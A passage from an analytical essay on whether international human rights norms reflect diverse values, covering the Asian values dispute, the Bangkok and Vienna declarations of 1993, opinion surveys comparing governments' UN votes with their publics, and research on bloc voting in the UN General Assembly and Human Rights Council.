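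Denmark responded to the burnings by banning the "inappropriate treatment" of important religious texts. Its parliament passed the ban by 94 votes to 77 in December 2023, and its government cited threats to national security. Sweden passed no such ban, but in February 2025 a Swedish court convicted a man who had taken part in several burnings for what he had expressed about Muslims. The court applied an existing law against incitement, which protects people rather than religious texts.

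The people most directly affected had little say in the Council. Sweden's Muslims are a minority in a country represented by one delegation, and foreign governments claimed to speak for them. Pakistan's Christians and Ahmadis had the same difficulty, since the delegation that represented them was asking for the ban.

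## The Asian values dispute and the declarations of Bangkok and Vienna

The dispute over insults to religion concerned a single limit on speech. In the early 1990s, several Asian governments complained much more broadly that the international list of rights reflected Western priorities and that Western governments were pressing it on everyone else. This is probably the best-organised charge of parochialism against global norms by any group of states. It was clearly tested in June 1993, when both sides had to agree on a text at the World Conference on Human Rights in Vienna.

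### The case as its advocates made it

Lee Kuan Yew, prime minister of Singapore from 1959 to 1990, thought the end of the Cold War had caused the pressure. In *Democracy and Human Rights for the World*, Lee (1992) told a Tokyo audience that the collapse of the Soviet Union had made the United States and its allies enthusiastic about achieving the same success in China, North Korea, Vietnam and the developing world.

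Lee gave his fullest account of the cultural difference in Zakaria's *Culture Is Destiny*, a 1994 interview in *Foreign Affairs*. He denied that there was an "Asian model as such", but held that people in East Asia see the individual as part of a family, and the family as part of a wider society. He said they want a well-ordered society first, because nobody can enjoy freedom amid disorder. He gave the example of drug control in Singapore, where an officer who sees someone behaving suspiciously can demand a urine sample and send the person for treatment if the test is positive. Lee said Americans would call that an invasion of individual rights, yet they did not mind when their army seized the president of Panama and put him in a Florida jail.

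Mahathir Mohamad, Malaysia's prime minister from 1981 to 2003, stressed power more than culture. He accused Western governments of using human rights and labour standards to hold back competitors. In 1997 he called for a review of the Universal Declaration, arguing that the great powers had written it without understanding what poor countries needed. The drafting records show that the great powers were not its only authors, but neither Malaysia nor Singapore was independent in 1948, so neither had a delegate at the drafting.

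Bilahari Kausikan, a Singaporean diplomat, made the most careful version of the Asian values argument in *An East Asian Approach to Human Rights* (1996). He accepted that some rights belong to everyone, writing that no country claims torture as part of its heritage and that poverty cannot justify murder. But he thought there were fewer such rights than Western governments assumed, and that most others were open to dispute even among Western countries. He also argued that the meaning of rights changes over time, and not always in a liberal direction, since Western states had been narrowing the right to asylum.

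Kausikan's most distinctive argument was about responsibility. If outsiders forced Singapore to permit racist speech and racial tension then wrecked its economy, the outsiders would not bear the loss. He concluded that the choice should belong to Singaporeans, who could vote the government out if they disagreed. The argument has some force against a distant body that decides which values to exclude, because its members may never have to live with the results.

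### Replies from Seoul, Cambridge and New York

Kim Dae-jung had opposed South Korea's military governments for decades and would become its president in 1998. In *Is Culture Destiny?*, Kim (1994) called Lee's view of Asian cultures self-serving and disputed the facts behind it. He argued that Asian governments interfered in daily life more than Western ones did, rather than leaving matters to the family. South Korea required every household to attend a monthly neighbourhood meeting to hear government directives, and Singapore regulated chewing gum.

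Kim also argued that Asia had democratic ideas of its own. Almost two thousand years before John Locke, the Chinese philosopher Mencius taught that people could overthrow a king who governed badly. Confucian scholars learned that they had a duty to criticize a monarch who did wrong, and some died for doing so. Kim conceded that Europeans had invented electoral democracy but said that it could still work in Asia, where many countries had already prospered by adopting a "Western" market economy.

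Kim was as selective with tradition as Lee was, since a scholar's duty to correct the king is very different from a peasant's right to vote. Sen (1997), in *Human Rights and Asian Values*, handled this problem better by dividing the modern idea of liberty into two parts, that freedom is valuable and that everyone should have it equally. Aristotle valued freedom but did not extend it to women and slaves. Historians who look for the parts separately find some of them in both ancient Asia and ancient Greece, but the complete idea in neither. Sen also doubted that Confucius was more authoritarian than Plato. When asked how to serve a prince, Confucius replied, "Tell him the truth even if it offends him." He also approved of a son who covered up his father's theft of a sheep, which suggests that loyalty to family and obedience to the state, the two supposed pillars of Asian values, can conflict.

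Singapore's government also made an economic argument. According to HURIGHTS OSAKA's *Human Rights and the Asian Perspective* (1997), Singapore's delegation at Vienna called growth the necessary foundation of any system that claims to advance human dignity, and China's said that development should come first where people lack food and clothing. Sen replied that systematic studies had found no clear relation, positive or negative, between political rights and growth. South Korea and China had grown fast under authoritarian rule, but so had democratic Botswana. The policies that economists credited for East Asia's success, such as land reform, schooling and openness to trade, did not require an authoritarian government.

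In 1993, Aryeh Neier, a founder of Human Rights Watch, answered an earlier article by Kausikan in the magazine *Foreign Policy*. Neier's reply, *Asia's Unacceptable Standard*, rejected the idea that a region could hold itself to a different standard on civil and political rights. Kausikan agreed that nobody could excuse torture, so the two disagreed most about rights such as free expression.

In 1994, Christopher Lingle, an American academic working in Singapore, wrote in the International Herald Tribune that some governments in the region relied on "a compliant judiciary to bankrupt opposition politicians". A Singapore court convicted him of contempt. Kausikan cited the case in his own defence, as an example of a country protecting its institutions under its own laws. But he had also argued that Singaporeans could change those laws through the ballot box, and Lingle had alleged that courts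 were removing politicians whom dissatisfied Singaporeans might vote for. A government that restricts free expression by punishing such allegations cannot cite its voters' silence as evidence that they agree with it.

### Two declarations from Bangkok

Asian governments met in Bangkok from 29 March to 2 April 1993 to prepare for the Vienna conference. They had refused Australia full membership, so it attended as an observer. *Report on the Bangkok Preparatory Meetings* (Walsh, 1993) lists 34 participating governments. They were divided. China, Singapore, Indonesia and Malaysia wanted room for cultural and political differences, while Japan said that criticising grave abuses was not interference and dissented from parts of the final text.

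The governments' text appears in the United Nations' *Final Declaration of the Regional Meeting for Asia* (1993). Paragraph 8 accepts that human rights are "universal in nature" but says governments must consider them in light of "a dynamic and evolving process of international norm-setting", while also keeping in mind "national and regional particularities" and the different backgrounds that countries have in history, culture and religion.

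Kausikan helped to write that paragraph. In a speech published as *1990s 'Asian values' advocate Bilahari explains the real reason* (2014), he called it a compromise between members such as Japan and South Korea on one side and Iran and China on the other. He also said that Singapore's main motive was geopolitical. It feared that the new Clinton administration would build its China policy around human rights and unsettle the region, so it joined the argument to give Washington a broader target than China and let tempers cool. His account makes the Bangkok Declaration weaker evidence that Asian governments found the global norms alien, since at least one of its drafters had other reasons for supporting it, though it does not refute what he wrote about rights.

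A few days earlier, about 240 people from 110 Asian and Pacific non-governmental organisations had met in the same city and written their own declaration. They declared that universal standards "are rooted in many cultures", that nobody should tolerate cultural practices that violate them, and that defending human rights abroad does not infringe sovereignty. They refused to trade one set of rights for another. Clarence Dias, a lawyer at the meeting, warned that people who were promised bread now and freedom later might get neither.

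The activists blamed the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and transnational companies for abuses, called for debt relief and a fairer world economy, and demanded self-determination for indigenous peoples, so they were not repeating a Western programme. They agreed with their governments that the West neglected economic injustice, but not that this excused repression. Sen's remark that those accused of promoting foreign values are often a country's own dissenters fits these activists well.

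These organisations were unelected and disagreed among themselves. Chandra Muzaffar, who directed a Malaysian group, accused some of betraying human rights by attending only to civil and political rights. Still, a body with one seat per government would have heard only the governments' declaration. Walsh reports that the governments gave each organisation one five-minute speech, and that Singapore's delegation complained about the activists' lack of modesty.

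### From Bangkok's wording to Vienna's

On 14 April, the UN Secretary-General circulated a working paper, *Consideration of the Final Outcome of the World Conference* (United Nations, 1993). It reversed the Bangkok formula by stating that regional and national differences "must contribute to the strengthening of the universality of human rights". According to *Contestation in Vienna* (Samuel, 1993), this line was still in the draft that reached the conference in June, and the states rejected it after much discussion.

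The final wording of paragraph 5 of the United Nations' *Vienna Declaration and Programme of Action* (1993) calls all human rights "universal, indivisible and interdependent and interrelated". It then repeats the Bangkok phrase about particularities and backgrounds almost word for word, and adds that these "must be borne in mind". But the phrase is now in a clause that begins with "While", and the main clause gives every state a duty to protect all human rights, whatever its political, economic or cultural system.

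The Bangkok sentence concedes that human rights are universal but requires that they be considered in context, whereas Vienna concedes that context matters but requires that the rights be protected. Vienna also omits Bangkok's phrase about an evolving process of norm-setting. Kausikan called that phrase a simple description of reality, but it would have let a government answer any criticism by saying that the norm in question was not yet settled.

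The wording changed somewhat in Asian governments' favour between April and June. The working paper would have allowed local differences to count only in favour of universal rights, whereas the final text leaves open whether they count for or against those rights.

Other parts of the two declarations changed as follows:

| Issue | Bangkok | Vienna |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism from abroad | States should not interfere in each other's affairs or use rights as political pressure | Protecting rights is a legitimate concern of the international community |
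| Development | A universal and inalienable right | The same, but a lack of development does not justify curtailing other rights |
| Aid | Donors should not make it depend on human rights | Countries should promote rights "without conditions attached" |

Governments that receive aid can read the last entry for Vienna as a ban on conditions set by donors, while donors can read it as a ban on excuses for violating rights.

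### How 171 states reached consensus

The draft that arrived in Vienna ran to 32 pages and had, by Samuel's count, about 200 bracketed passages, which marked disagreement. The United Nations' *Report of the World Conference on Human Rights* (1993) records that 171 states attended and every government had a seat on the committee that negotiated the text. The committee met 20 times in 11 days. More than 800 non-governmental organisations also came, but governments kept them out of the closed sessions, so they had to lobby on the basis of hearsay. The conference also excluded the Dalai Lama, reportedly at China's insistence.

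As time ran out, procedure began to determine the content. Samuel reports that the committee's chairman, Gilberto Saboia of Brazil, refused to reopen any paragraph that governments had already agreed on in Geneva, so a weak clause survived that protects the media only "within the framework of national law". The hardest remaining question was whether to recommend a UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, which many Western states wanted and several Asian ones opposed. The Los Angeles Times' *Delegates Adopt Sweeping Human Rights Declaration* reports that after about 20 hours of almost continuous debate, delegates applauded an endorsement of a compromise draft. Saboia immediately declared a consensus, reportedly over Syria's vehement objections. He used the chair to pass a proposal that lacked unanimous support, whereas President Wilson had used it in 1919 to stop one that a majority supported.

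The full conference adopted the declaration by acclamation on 25 June. The disputed recommendation only asked the General Assembly to consider creating the post, but the Assembly created it that December.

### Whether Vienna absorbed the objection or papered over it

On the more favourable reading, the conference kept the sound part of the objection and discarded the rest, as supporters of diverse bodies hope such bodies will do. The best evidence is the right to development. In 1986, the United States had cast the only vote against the General Assembly's declaration of that right. It accepted the right at Vienna, and UN officials told the Los Angeles Times that this change of policy had helped to prevent a confrontation between rich and poor countries. The Asian governments lost the argument that poverty excuses repression, so each side gave up a position that suited its own circumstances.

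The declaration also condemns violence and harassment against women "resulting from cultural prejudice", and so puts women's safety above custom when the two conflict. Women's organisations had lobbied for such language for more than two years.

On the other reading, the governments merely agreed on wording that each could interpret in its own way. Samuel complained that the need for consensus had produced "vague formulations that could mean all things to all people". Two accounts of the text support this reading. The Los Angeles Times reported that the text rejected the claim that cultural differences mean human rights must differ, while Sen, four years later, credited China with ensuring that the declarations left room for regional diversity.

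In 1994, Singapore caned Michael Fay, an American teenager, for vandalism. Both Singapore and a critic of the caning could defend their positions while following paragraph 5. Singapore could say that it respected the ban on cruel punishment and had borne its own circumstances in mind when interpreting it. The critic could reply that the ban applied regardless of Singapore's cultural system. Kim noted that many Americans thought Fay deserved the caning, so opinion did not divide strictly by culture.

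The first reading is right about blanket exemptions, because after Vienna no government could cite the agreed text to argue that culture or poverty exempted it from a right altogether. The second is right about particular cases, because the states had, in Sunstein's terms, agreed on a general principle without agreeing on what it implied. That was useful for a declaration, since governments could go on arguing about caning for decades. But a body making an exclusion decision would have to rule on the equivalent of the Fay case at once, and a sentence like paragraph 5 would give its members no basis for deciding it.

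### The formula after 1993

The Bangkok wording returned in the Human Rights Declaration that the ten members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) adopted in Phnom Penh in November 2012, which suggests that Vienna had not resolved the objection. Article 7 opens with Vienna's statement that all human rights are universal and indivisible. It then adds that their realisation "must be considered in the regional and national context", bearing in mind different political, economic, legal, social, cultural, historical and religious backgrounds. It leaves out Vienna's duty to protect rights regardless of a state's system, so the instruction is once again to consider context. Under another article, people's enjoyment of rights must be balanced with the performance of duties, and the declaration's list of rights omits freedom of association.

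More than 50 civil society groups denounced the text, and the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Navi Pillay, criticised both its limits on rights and the secrecy of the drafting. When the leaders adopted it, they also promised to implement it in accordance with the Vienna Declaration, and critics could cite that promise. ASEAN's members ranged from democracies such as Indonesia and the Philippines to one-party states such as Vietnam and Laos, but all were from one region. Without Latin American, African and Western states taking part, they restored much of what the global conference had removed. This is some evidence that the wider membership had mattered in 1993, although ASEAN also decided by consensus, which gave its least liberal members a veto.

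China has taken the argument furthest. *Asian Values and the Universality of Human Rights* (Li, 2004) quotes a 1991 Chinese white paper that placed human rights "by and large within the sovereignty of each state". China's diplomats still object to interference, but they now also propose their own norms. In 2017, the Human Rights Council adopted a Chinese resolution on development's contribution to human rights. That December, a forum in Beijing of developing countries issued a declaration that called subsistence and development the primary basic rights and used almost the same language as ASEAN about national contexts and backgrounds.

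Since 2023, China has also promoted a Global Civilization Initiative, which asks countries to respect the diversity of civilisations and not to impose their values on others. In 2024, the General Assembly agreed to a Chinese proposal for an annual day of dialogue among civilisations. Sen wanted people from different societies to question each other's customs, whereas China's initiative treats diversity as a reason for restraint and leaves each government to say what its civilisation values.

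## Whether governments speak for their peoples' values: opinion surveys

When a government says what its civilisation values, it is partly making a claim about public opinion that pollsters can check. The result matters because a body made up of states contains a great variety of outlooks if delegates represent their peoples' values, but may contain much less if they represent only their rulers' preferences.

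A delegate is likely to express the public's values only if four conditions hold. People must be free to say what they think, or the government cannot find out. The government needs a reason to follow their views, such as an election it might lose. The foreign ministry must base its vote on the question itself rather than on what an ally wants. People must also agree enough for one vote to represent them.

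Many governments fail the first two conditions because they punish critics and hold no free elections. Elected governments can still ignore minorities. The third condition can fail even in a healthy democracy, since few people vote for a party based on what its diplomats do at the United Nations.

### Obedience and liberty in Asia

The Asian leaders who said that their peoples put order before individual freedom made such a claim. Nathan, in *From the Classics to Today*, reports relevant answers from the Asian Barometer, a survey that local teams run in 14 countries and territories with a common questionnaire. The figures combine two rounds, and those for China cover 7,541 people interviewed in 2011 and between 2014 and 2016.

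| Statement | China | Singapore | South Korea | Taiwan | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children should do what their parents ask, even if it is unreasonable (% agreeing) | 34 | 41 | 46 | 29 | 25 |
| Government leaders are like the head of a family, and we should follow their decisions (% disagreeing) | 32 | 40 | 62 | 77 | 82 |
| The government should decide whether certain ideas may be discussed (% disagreeing) | 38 | 38 | 56 | 75 | 80 |

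Only two in five Singaporeans rejected the comparison of leaders to the head of a family, so their government had some basis for describing them as deferential. But it could not speak for all of Asia. China and Taiwan share a Confucian heritage, yet people in Taiwan were more than twice as likely as people in China to reject the comparison. *Asian vs. liberal democracy*, which uses data from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center, also finds wide differences within the region.

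A government and its public may agree partly because the government has shaped the public's values. Singapore is rich and highly educated, which usually goes with less traditional attitudes, but its people are about as traditional as China's. Nathan suggests that official promotion of Confucian values may explain this. If so, the survey measures what Sen called the values that dominate in a society, not necessarily the ones that open discussion would support.

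Public support for free speech elsewhere also tends to match how much of it governments allow. The Future of Free Speech (2025), a research group, surveyed 33 countries in October 2024 and averaged the answers to eight questions about censorship and controversial speech. Support ranged from 54% to 88% and was generally higher where people had more free speech, but people in India, Hungary and Venezuela wanted considerably more than they had. The general pattern could mean that governments follow opinion, or that people come to value the freedoms they are used to.

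Attitudes to obedience also change within a lifetime. The World Values Survey asks people to choose from a list of qualities that children should learn at home, including obedience. According to King's College London's *Parenting priorities*, Britons have come to see obedience as less important over the past three decades. A delegate who defends a nation's traditional values may be defending the values of its older citizens.

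### Nineteen governments and their publics

Votes and opinions on "defamation of religions" can be compared directly, because pollsters asked about the issue in the same year that the General Assembly voted on it. WorldPublicOpinion.org's *Majorities Reject Banning Defamation of Religion* (2009) reports interviews with 18,487 people in 20 countries and territories between 25 April and 9 July 2009. Given two statements to choose from, on average 57% chose the one saying that people should be allowed to criticise a religion publicly "because people should have freedom of speech". Another 34% chose the one saying that governments should have the right to fine or imprison people who do so, because the criticism could defame the religion.

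The Assembly adopted that year's resolution in December, and the roll call from its *65th plenary meeting* shows how 19 of the governments voted. (The Palestinian territories, also in the poll, had no vote.)

| The public's more common answer | Government voted for the resolution | Government abstained | Government voted against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow criticism | Azerbaijan, Russia, Turkey | Kenya | Britain, Chile, France, Germany, Mexico, Poland, South Korea, Ukraine, United States |
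| Allow punishment | Egypt, Indonesia, Iraq, Nigeria, Pakistan | India | None |

Fourteen of the 19 governments voted the way their publics leaned, two abstained, and three voted the opposite way, all in favor of the resolution. The governments voted 9 to 8 against it, but would have voted 13 to 6 against it if each had followed its public.

Azerbaijan and Turkey belonged to the Organisation of the Islamic Conference, which sponsored the resolution. Syria's delegate, explaining the members' position, told the Assembly that campaigns of hate speech against Muslims used freedom of expression as a cover, that this freedom carried duties, and that states should take "all possible legal and administrative measures" against anti-Islamic campaigns. In Azerbaijan, however, 67% of people thought the law should allow criticism of religion. In Turkey 54% did, though given the poll's margin of error,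 the true share may not have been a majority.

The comparison is imperfect because the resolution also condemned discrimination against Muslims, so a Turk could consistently support it and oppose jailing critics. A lack of competitive elections also does not fully explain the mismatches between governments and their publics. Turkey had a mismatch even though it held competitive elections. Egypt's elections did not threaten its president, yet his government's vote agreed with 71% of the public.

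Plouffe (2025) tested a looser connection across many countries, between how the public views a foreign country and how similarly their government and that country's government vote in the Assembly. Plouffe found evidence that public opinion matters even on issues that get little attention. But a government that votes with countries its people like may still ignore their views on the question being voted on.

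### Japan and the nuclear ban

In 2017, 122 states adopted a treaty that bans nuclear weapons. Japan has not joined it and, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *Japan*, has consistently voted against the UN General Assembly's annual resolutions supporting it. *Japan Explanation of Vote (Cluster 1)* (2025), from Japan's delegation to the Conference on Disarmament, gives the official reason: Japan shares the goal of eliminating nuclear weapons, but progress requires engagement with the states that have them.

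Baron, Gibbons and Herzog (2020), in *Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, surveyed 1,333 people online in August 2019. They gave 260 of them a short description of the treaty and asked, "Do you think Japan should join the Nuclear Weapon Ban Treaty?" Of these, 75% said yes and 17.7% said no. Even among supporters of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party, 72% were in favour. The other respondents first read either an argument against joining, for example that the treaty might undermine American protection, or a false claim that most people like them opposed it. Support stayed between 72% and 75%. The survey began on the anniversary of the bombing of Nagasaki, which may have raised these figures, but a poll by the broadcaster NHK found 65.9% in favour.

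To explain the gap, Baron and colleagues point to the United States, which pressed Japan to stay out of both the negotiations and the treaty. Fear of the Japanese government does not explain the gap, because Japan is a democracy.

Still, the government was not simply ignoring its people. Akiyama (2026), in *Talking Points*, describes a 2023 survey of 1,200 people in which nearly 67% called nuclear disarmament a high priority. Nearly 87% called the American alliance a critical pillar of national security, and a similar share valued the American nuclear umbrella. Japan's public wants two things that may conflict, and its diplomats have chosen between them. Any delegate has to make such choices, and a poll that asks about each aim separately cannot show which one the public would give up.

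### What polls miss

People often approve of a principle and reject its applications. In an earlier version of its survey, run in 2021, The Future of Free Speech found that about 90% supported free speech in principle, but far fewer supported it for speech that offended a religion or a minority. In Indonesia in 2008, WorldPublicOpinion.org found that 94% thought it at least somewhat important that people be able to express any opinion, including criticism of religious leaders, but 55% also thought the government should be able to ban discussion of certain political or religious views. A survey that asks only about principles will therefore exaggerate how much the world agrees.

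Small changes in wording matter too. In the 2009 poll, 89% of Americans would let people "criticize" a religion, while in a Pew Research Center survey, 77% would let them say things offensive to religion. Translators can introduce such a change by accident if the nearest word for "criticize" in another language suggests insult. "Democracy" is an even harder word because people can understand it differently. The World Values Survey asks how essential various things are to democracy, including that people obey their rulers. Two people who both want democracy may give that item opposite scores.

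Fear among respondents is harder to measure. Nathan had to leave 30% of Vietnamese respondents and 25% of Chinese ones out of one analysis because they had not answered every question it used, compared with 7% in Japan. Some questions were abstract, and some people may have thought them too sensitive. Nathan suspects that people with traditional values may have been especially reluctant to answer, so those left out were not necessarily dissidents.

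Some opinions are also barely formed. In a parallel experiment in the United States, Baron and colleagues found that a single argument about security or the treaty's weaknesses reduced support for the nuclear ban by nearly 20 percentage points. An American delegate who followed the first poll would have represented a view that many people were ready to give up.

### Disagreement inside countries

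Even an accurate poll may not give a delegate a single view to represent. If the 20 publics in the 2009 poll count equally, differences between them account for only about a seventh of the variation in whether people would allow criticism of religion. The rest is disagreement within each public. *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) pooled 558 studies of cultural values and found that about 80% of the variation lay within countries. Part of that within-country variation is noise, because people with the same values can answer a questionnaire differently.

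Some of the divisions are predictable. In China, younger, better-educated and urban people are more likely to reject statements such as the one comparing leaders to the head of a family. Other divisions do not follow the lines an organiser would expect. In Nigeria, 54% of Christians and 53% of Muslims would allow punishment for criticising a religion, so a body that seated one of each for balance would have gained almost no diversity of opinion on this question. WorldPublicOpinion.org suggests that both groups wanted to prevent more sectarian violence.

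Choosing members by nationality therefore captures the smaller part of the variation in values, though it is the part that helps expose a prejudice shared by a whole country.

### Who may speak for a people

If governments represent their peoples' values so unevenly, their agreement may not be enough to give a global body authority. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) argue that the consent of states is not sufficient to give such bodies the right to rule, because many governments violate their citizens' rights and so have no legitimacy to pass on. They also reject requiring every state's consent as a way to protect weak states from strong ones. This would give a "legitimacy veto to tyrannies", they argue, and weak states have more to fear from what strong ones do outside institutions.

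They give more weight to democracies that respect rights, and presume that a global body is illegitimate without those states' continuing consent. But they do not think this consent is enough, because voters are far removed from what international officials decide, and democratic governments answer to their own citizens, not to everyone their decisions affect. They also do not think the body must be a global democracy, since no worldwide public regularly debates common problems.

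Buchanan and Keohane's own standard also requires that the body not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, that it do better than the available alternatives and that it follow its own rules. It must also let outsiders challenge its goals, so that it can revise them. People in Azerbaijan, for example, could then be heard through independent critics when their government does not speak for them. The need to stay open to revision also makes a permanent exclusion hard to defend, because Buchanan and Keohane excuse a body's moral uncertainty partly on the ground that it can correct itself.

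Rawls was more willing to accept undemocratic representatives. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he argued that liberal peoples should treat "decent" ones as equals. A decent people has no aggressive aims and respects basic human rights. It need not hold elections, but its government must consult the groups that make up society, allow dissent and give dissenters a serious answer. Rawls imagined a Muslim country, Kazanistan, that reserves its highest offices for Muslims but tolerates other religions and listens to their members.

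By this standard, a government's vote matching a poll is not enough. Egypt's vote matched one in 2009, but Egypt jailed and tortured opponents, so it was not decent in Rawls's sense. The philosopher Kok-Chor Tan objects that Rawls's tolerance of decent societies leaves dissenters in them without enough protection. Consultation through groups is a particular problem for people who disagree with their own group's leaders. Rawls saw part of this problem and suggested that most members of a body speaking for an oppressed group should come from that group.

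A more practical view is that states are the only workable representatives, whatever their faults. Almost everyone lives under one, and states have the officials, money and force to carry out what they agree. Activists and religious leaders can claim to speak for millions of people who never chose them. Lefkowitz (2016) offers some support in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, arguing that international institutions can earn some legitimacy from the good they do, without being democratic. But Lefkowitz also relies on the fact that people in different countries do not yet depend on each other enough for justice to require a common legal order that greatly reduces state sovereignty. A single division of the future's resources would bind everyone, so that part of the argument would no longer apply.

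The practical view is most convincing about enforcement, since an exclusion would have little effect if powerful states refused to respect it. It is much less convincing about who should make the judgments, because states could agree to carry out a body's rulings without supplying its members, much as they enforce the decisions of courts whose judges do not take instructions from them.

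## How states vote on human rights: blocs, records and aid

When states supply a body's members, recorded votes are the most direct evidence of how those members decide. A delegate may vote on the merits of a text, go along with neighbouring states, protect a government that fears criticism, or please a donor. The motive matters because the case for a diverse body depends on members judging independently.

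### Turning votes into positions

The simplest way to compare two states is to count how often they vote alike, but the result depends heavily on what comes to a vote. According to the US State Department's *Voting Practices in the United Nations for 2019*, about a quarter of the resolutions that the General Assembly adopts by vote concern Israel, and this greatly affects the scores of countries that oppose them. If a war leads to a dozen resolutions one year and none the next, agreement scores will change even if no government has changed its position.

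Many researchers therefore estimate "ideal points", or positions on a scale. One version of the method comes from school testing, where examiners estimate each pupil's ability and identify the questions that best separate strong pupils from weak ones. In the version for votes, a state votes yes with probability F(θβ − α). Here θ is the state's position, β is how sharply the resolution separates states at opposite ends of the scale, α is how hard the resolution is to support, and F is a function that turns any number into a probability.

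Suppose α is 0 and F is the standard logistic function. If β is 2, a state at +1 votes yes 88% of the time and a state at −1 votes yes 12% of the time, so the vote is strong evidence of a state's position. If β is 0.2, the figures are 55% and 45%, and the vote is very weak evidence. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the votes, so nobody has to decide in advance which side of each vote favours human rights.

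Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten (2017), in *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data*, placed states on a single scale for each year from 1946 to 2012. They interpret the scale as measuring attitudes to the US-led liberal international order. To make the years comparable, they relied on resolutions that recur in the General Assembly with very similar content. If a state switches from yes to no on such a resolution, its position on the scale has probably changed. Häge and Hug (2016), in *Consensus Decisions and Similarity Measures in International Organizations*, object that this method assumes both that a single scale can capture the disagreement and that a repeated resolution divides states the same way every year.

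A more basic limitation is that ideal points show which states vote together but not why. Two delegates with the same position may share a conviction, or one may be following the other.

### What roll calls leave out

The Assembly makes most of its decisions without a roll call. Häge and Hug calculate that studies of roll calls leave out between 50% and 90% of its resolutions, depending on the year. Suppose two states vote the same way on 4 of 10 roll calls, or 40%. If the Assembly adopts another 30 resolutions by consensus and a researcher counts each as agreement, the two states agree on 34 of 40, or 85%.

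Neither figure is obviously right. The lower one leaves out everything the two states accepted by consensus, and the higher one counts silence as support. Steinberg's account of trade talks gives reason to doubt that silence means agreement. Häge and Hug reply that pressure can produce a yes vote as well as silence. They also show that some consensus texts are important. The State Department began listing important ones in 1988, and for long periods it has listed more of them than important roll-call votes.

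Failed proposals are even harder to study. Fjelstul, Hug and Kilby (2022), in *Decision-Making in the United Nations General Assembly*, found that the UN's digital library omits drafts that the Assembly voted down. A dataset that many scholars use instead has no amendments for 27 of the sessions since 1974. This is a serious gap for research on limits on values, because the bans a body rejects are as informative as the ones it adopts.

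States can also accept a resolution and try to undermine it later. *Defunding human rights*, by the UN-monitoring campaign group ISHR, tracks attempts in the Assembly's budget committee to remove money for investigations the Human Rights Council has ordered. None had succeeded by the time of its analysis, but a study of votes in the Council would miss these disputes.

Abstentions also make votes hard to interpret. At its session in February and March 2026, the Council adopted a resolution on South Sudan by 25 votes to 4, with 18 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *61st regular session of the Human Rights Council* (2026). Support looks overwhelming if researchers ignore the abstentions, but the vote becomes 25 to 22 if they count them as polite opposition.

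### Which subjects divide the Council

The UN Human Rights Council adopts most of its resolutions without a vote. In 2025 it voted on 25 of the 92 it adopted (Ultes 2026, *Kongruenzen im Abstimmungsverhalten mit Deutschland und China im UN-Menschenrechtsrat 2025*).

*Vote Contestation at the United Nations Human Rights Council* examines all 1,338 resolutions that the Council adopted up to 2021. It calculates how divided the Council was, on average, over the resolutions containing each word or pair of words. Resolutions on women's rights had consensus support, and even those on torture and similar abuses met little opposition. The Council was most divided over intervention and economic rights, on which developing countries challenged Western dominance.

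That suggests abusive governments do not routinely vote against condemning abuse. Most seem willing to condemn torture in general, and the harder disputes are over who may interfere in a country's affairs and what rich countries owe poor ones. But the analysis covers only resolutions that passed, and sponsors may have won agreement on torture by leaving out anything a particular government would have found uncomfortable.

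DefendDefenders (2022), an African human rights organisation, found that African states support most of the Council's thematic resolutions, which deal with a subject such as torture or free expression, and often play a key role in getting them adopted. Their record on resolutions about a particular country is more ambiguous. An exclusion decision would be more like a country resolution, because it would name the party that loses.

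The same votes differed between regions, but also within them. Ultes compared each member's votes in 2025 with Germany's. Bulgaria agreed with Germany most often, followed closely by Albania, Czechia, North Macedonia and Romania. Algeria, Bangladesh, China, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Indonesia, Kuwait and Sudan each agreed with Germany only once. But Malawi, Ghana, Gambia and Morocco sided with Germany more often than other African members, and DefendDefenders also stresses how much African states differ from each other.

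### A state's own record, or its neighbours'

*Do human rights offenders oppose human rights resolutions in the United Nations?* (Boockmann and Dreher, 2010) tested whether abusive governments vote against human rights resolutions to protect themselves. Such governments have a motive to do so. Lebovic and Voeten had found that countries condemned by the old Commission on Human Rights later received less multilateral aid, particularly from the World Bank.

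Boockmann and Dreher analysed about 13,000 votes on 173 General Assembly resolutions between 1980 and 2002. They counted a vote as favouring human rights if it matched the position of France, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain. They measured each state's human rights record by how far its government practised torture, killings, disappearances and political imprisonment.

Before accounting for how each state's region voted, Boockmann and Dreher found that governments with the worst human rights records were 13 percentage points less likely to vote for human rights than those with the best. When they included the regional vote, measured as the share of the region's states voting for human rights minus the share voting against, the effect of a state's own record shrank to between zero and 5 points and was no longer statistically significant.

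An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose three of the four governments in one region practise torture, and one of the four in another region does. All four governments in the first region vote against a resolution, and all four in the second vote for it. Three of the four torturing governments therefore oppose the resolution, compared with one of the four others. Torture appears to explain the votes, even though within each region the governments that torture vote the same way as those that don't.

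Boockmann and Dreher conclude that abusive governments tend to vote for human rights if their region respects them, and that governments that respect human rights tend to vote against them if their region is abusive. However, governments that denied their people political freedoms, such as free speech and participation, were more likely to vote against human rights even after allowing for region.

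Hug and Lukács (2013), in *Preferences or blocs?*, reached a different conclusion about the Human Rights Council. They studied 70 contested votes between 2006 and 2010, with 64 states taking part in at least some of them. In a single model, they estimated each state's ideal point and how far it depended on the state's preferences and on its membership of the European Union or the Organisation of the Islamic Conference (OIC). They inferred a state's preferences from its use of torture, whether it was a democracy and how many human rights treaties it had ratified.

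In the main results, frequent torture shifted a state's position by about 1.6 points on the model's scale. OIC membership shifted it by about as much in the same direction, and EU membership by about half as much in the opposite direction. Hug and Lukács then repeated the analysis with a broader measure of political terror and a different measure of democracy. In that version, the worst records shifted a state's position by about 2.4 points and OIC membership by about 1.4, while the effect of EU membership was no longer distinguishable from zero.

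They conclude that preferences outweigh blocs. They also write that the OIC's effect disappears in one version of this second analysis, but their reported range for that effect, 0.44 to 2.46, excludes zero. The results therefore support the conclusion about preferences better than the claim that the OIC's effect disappears.

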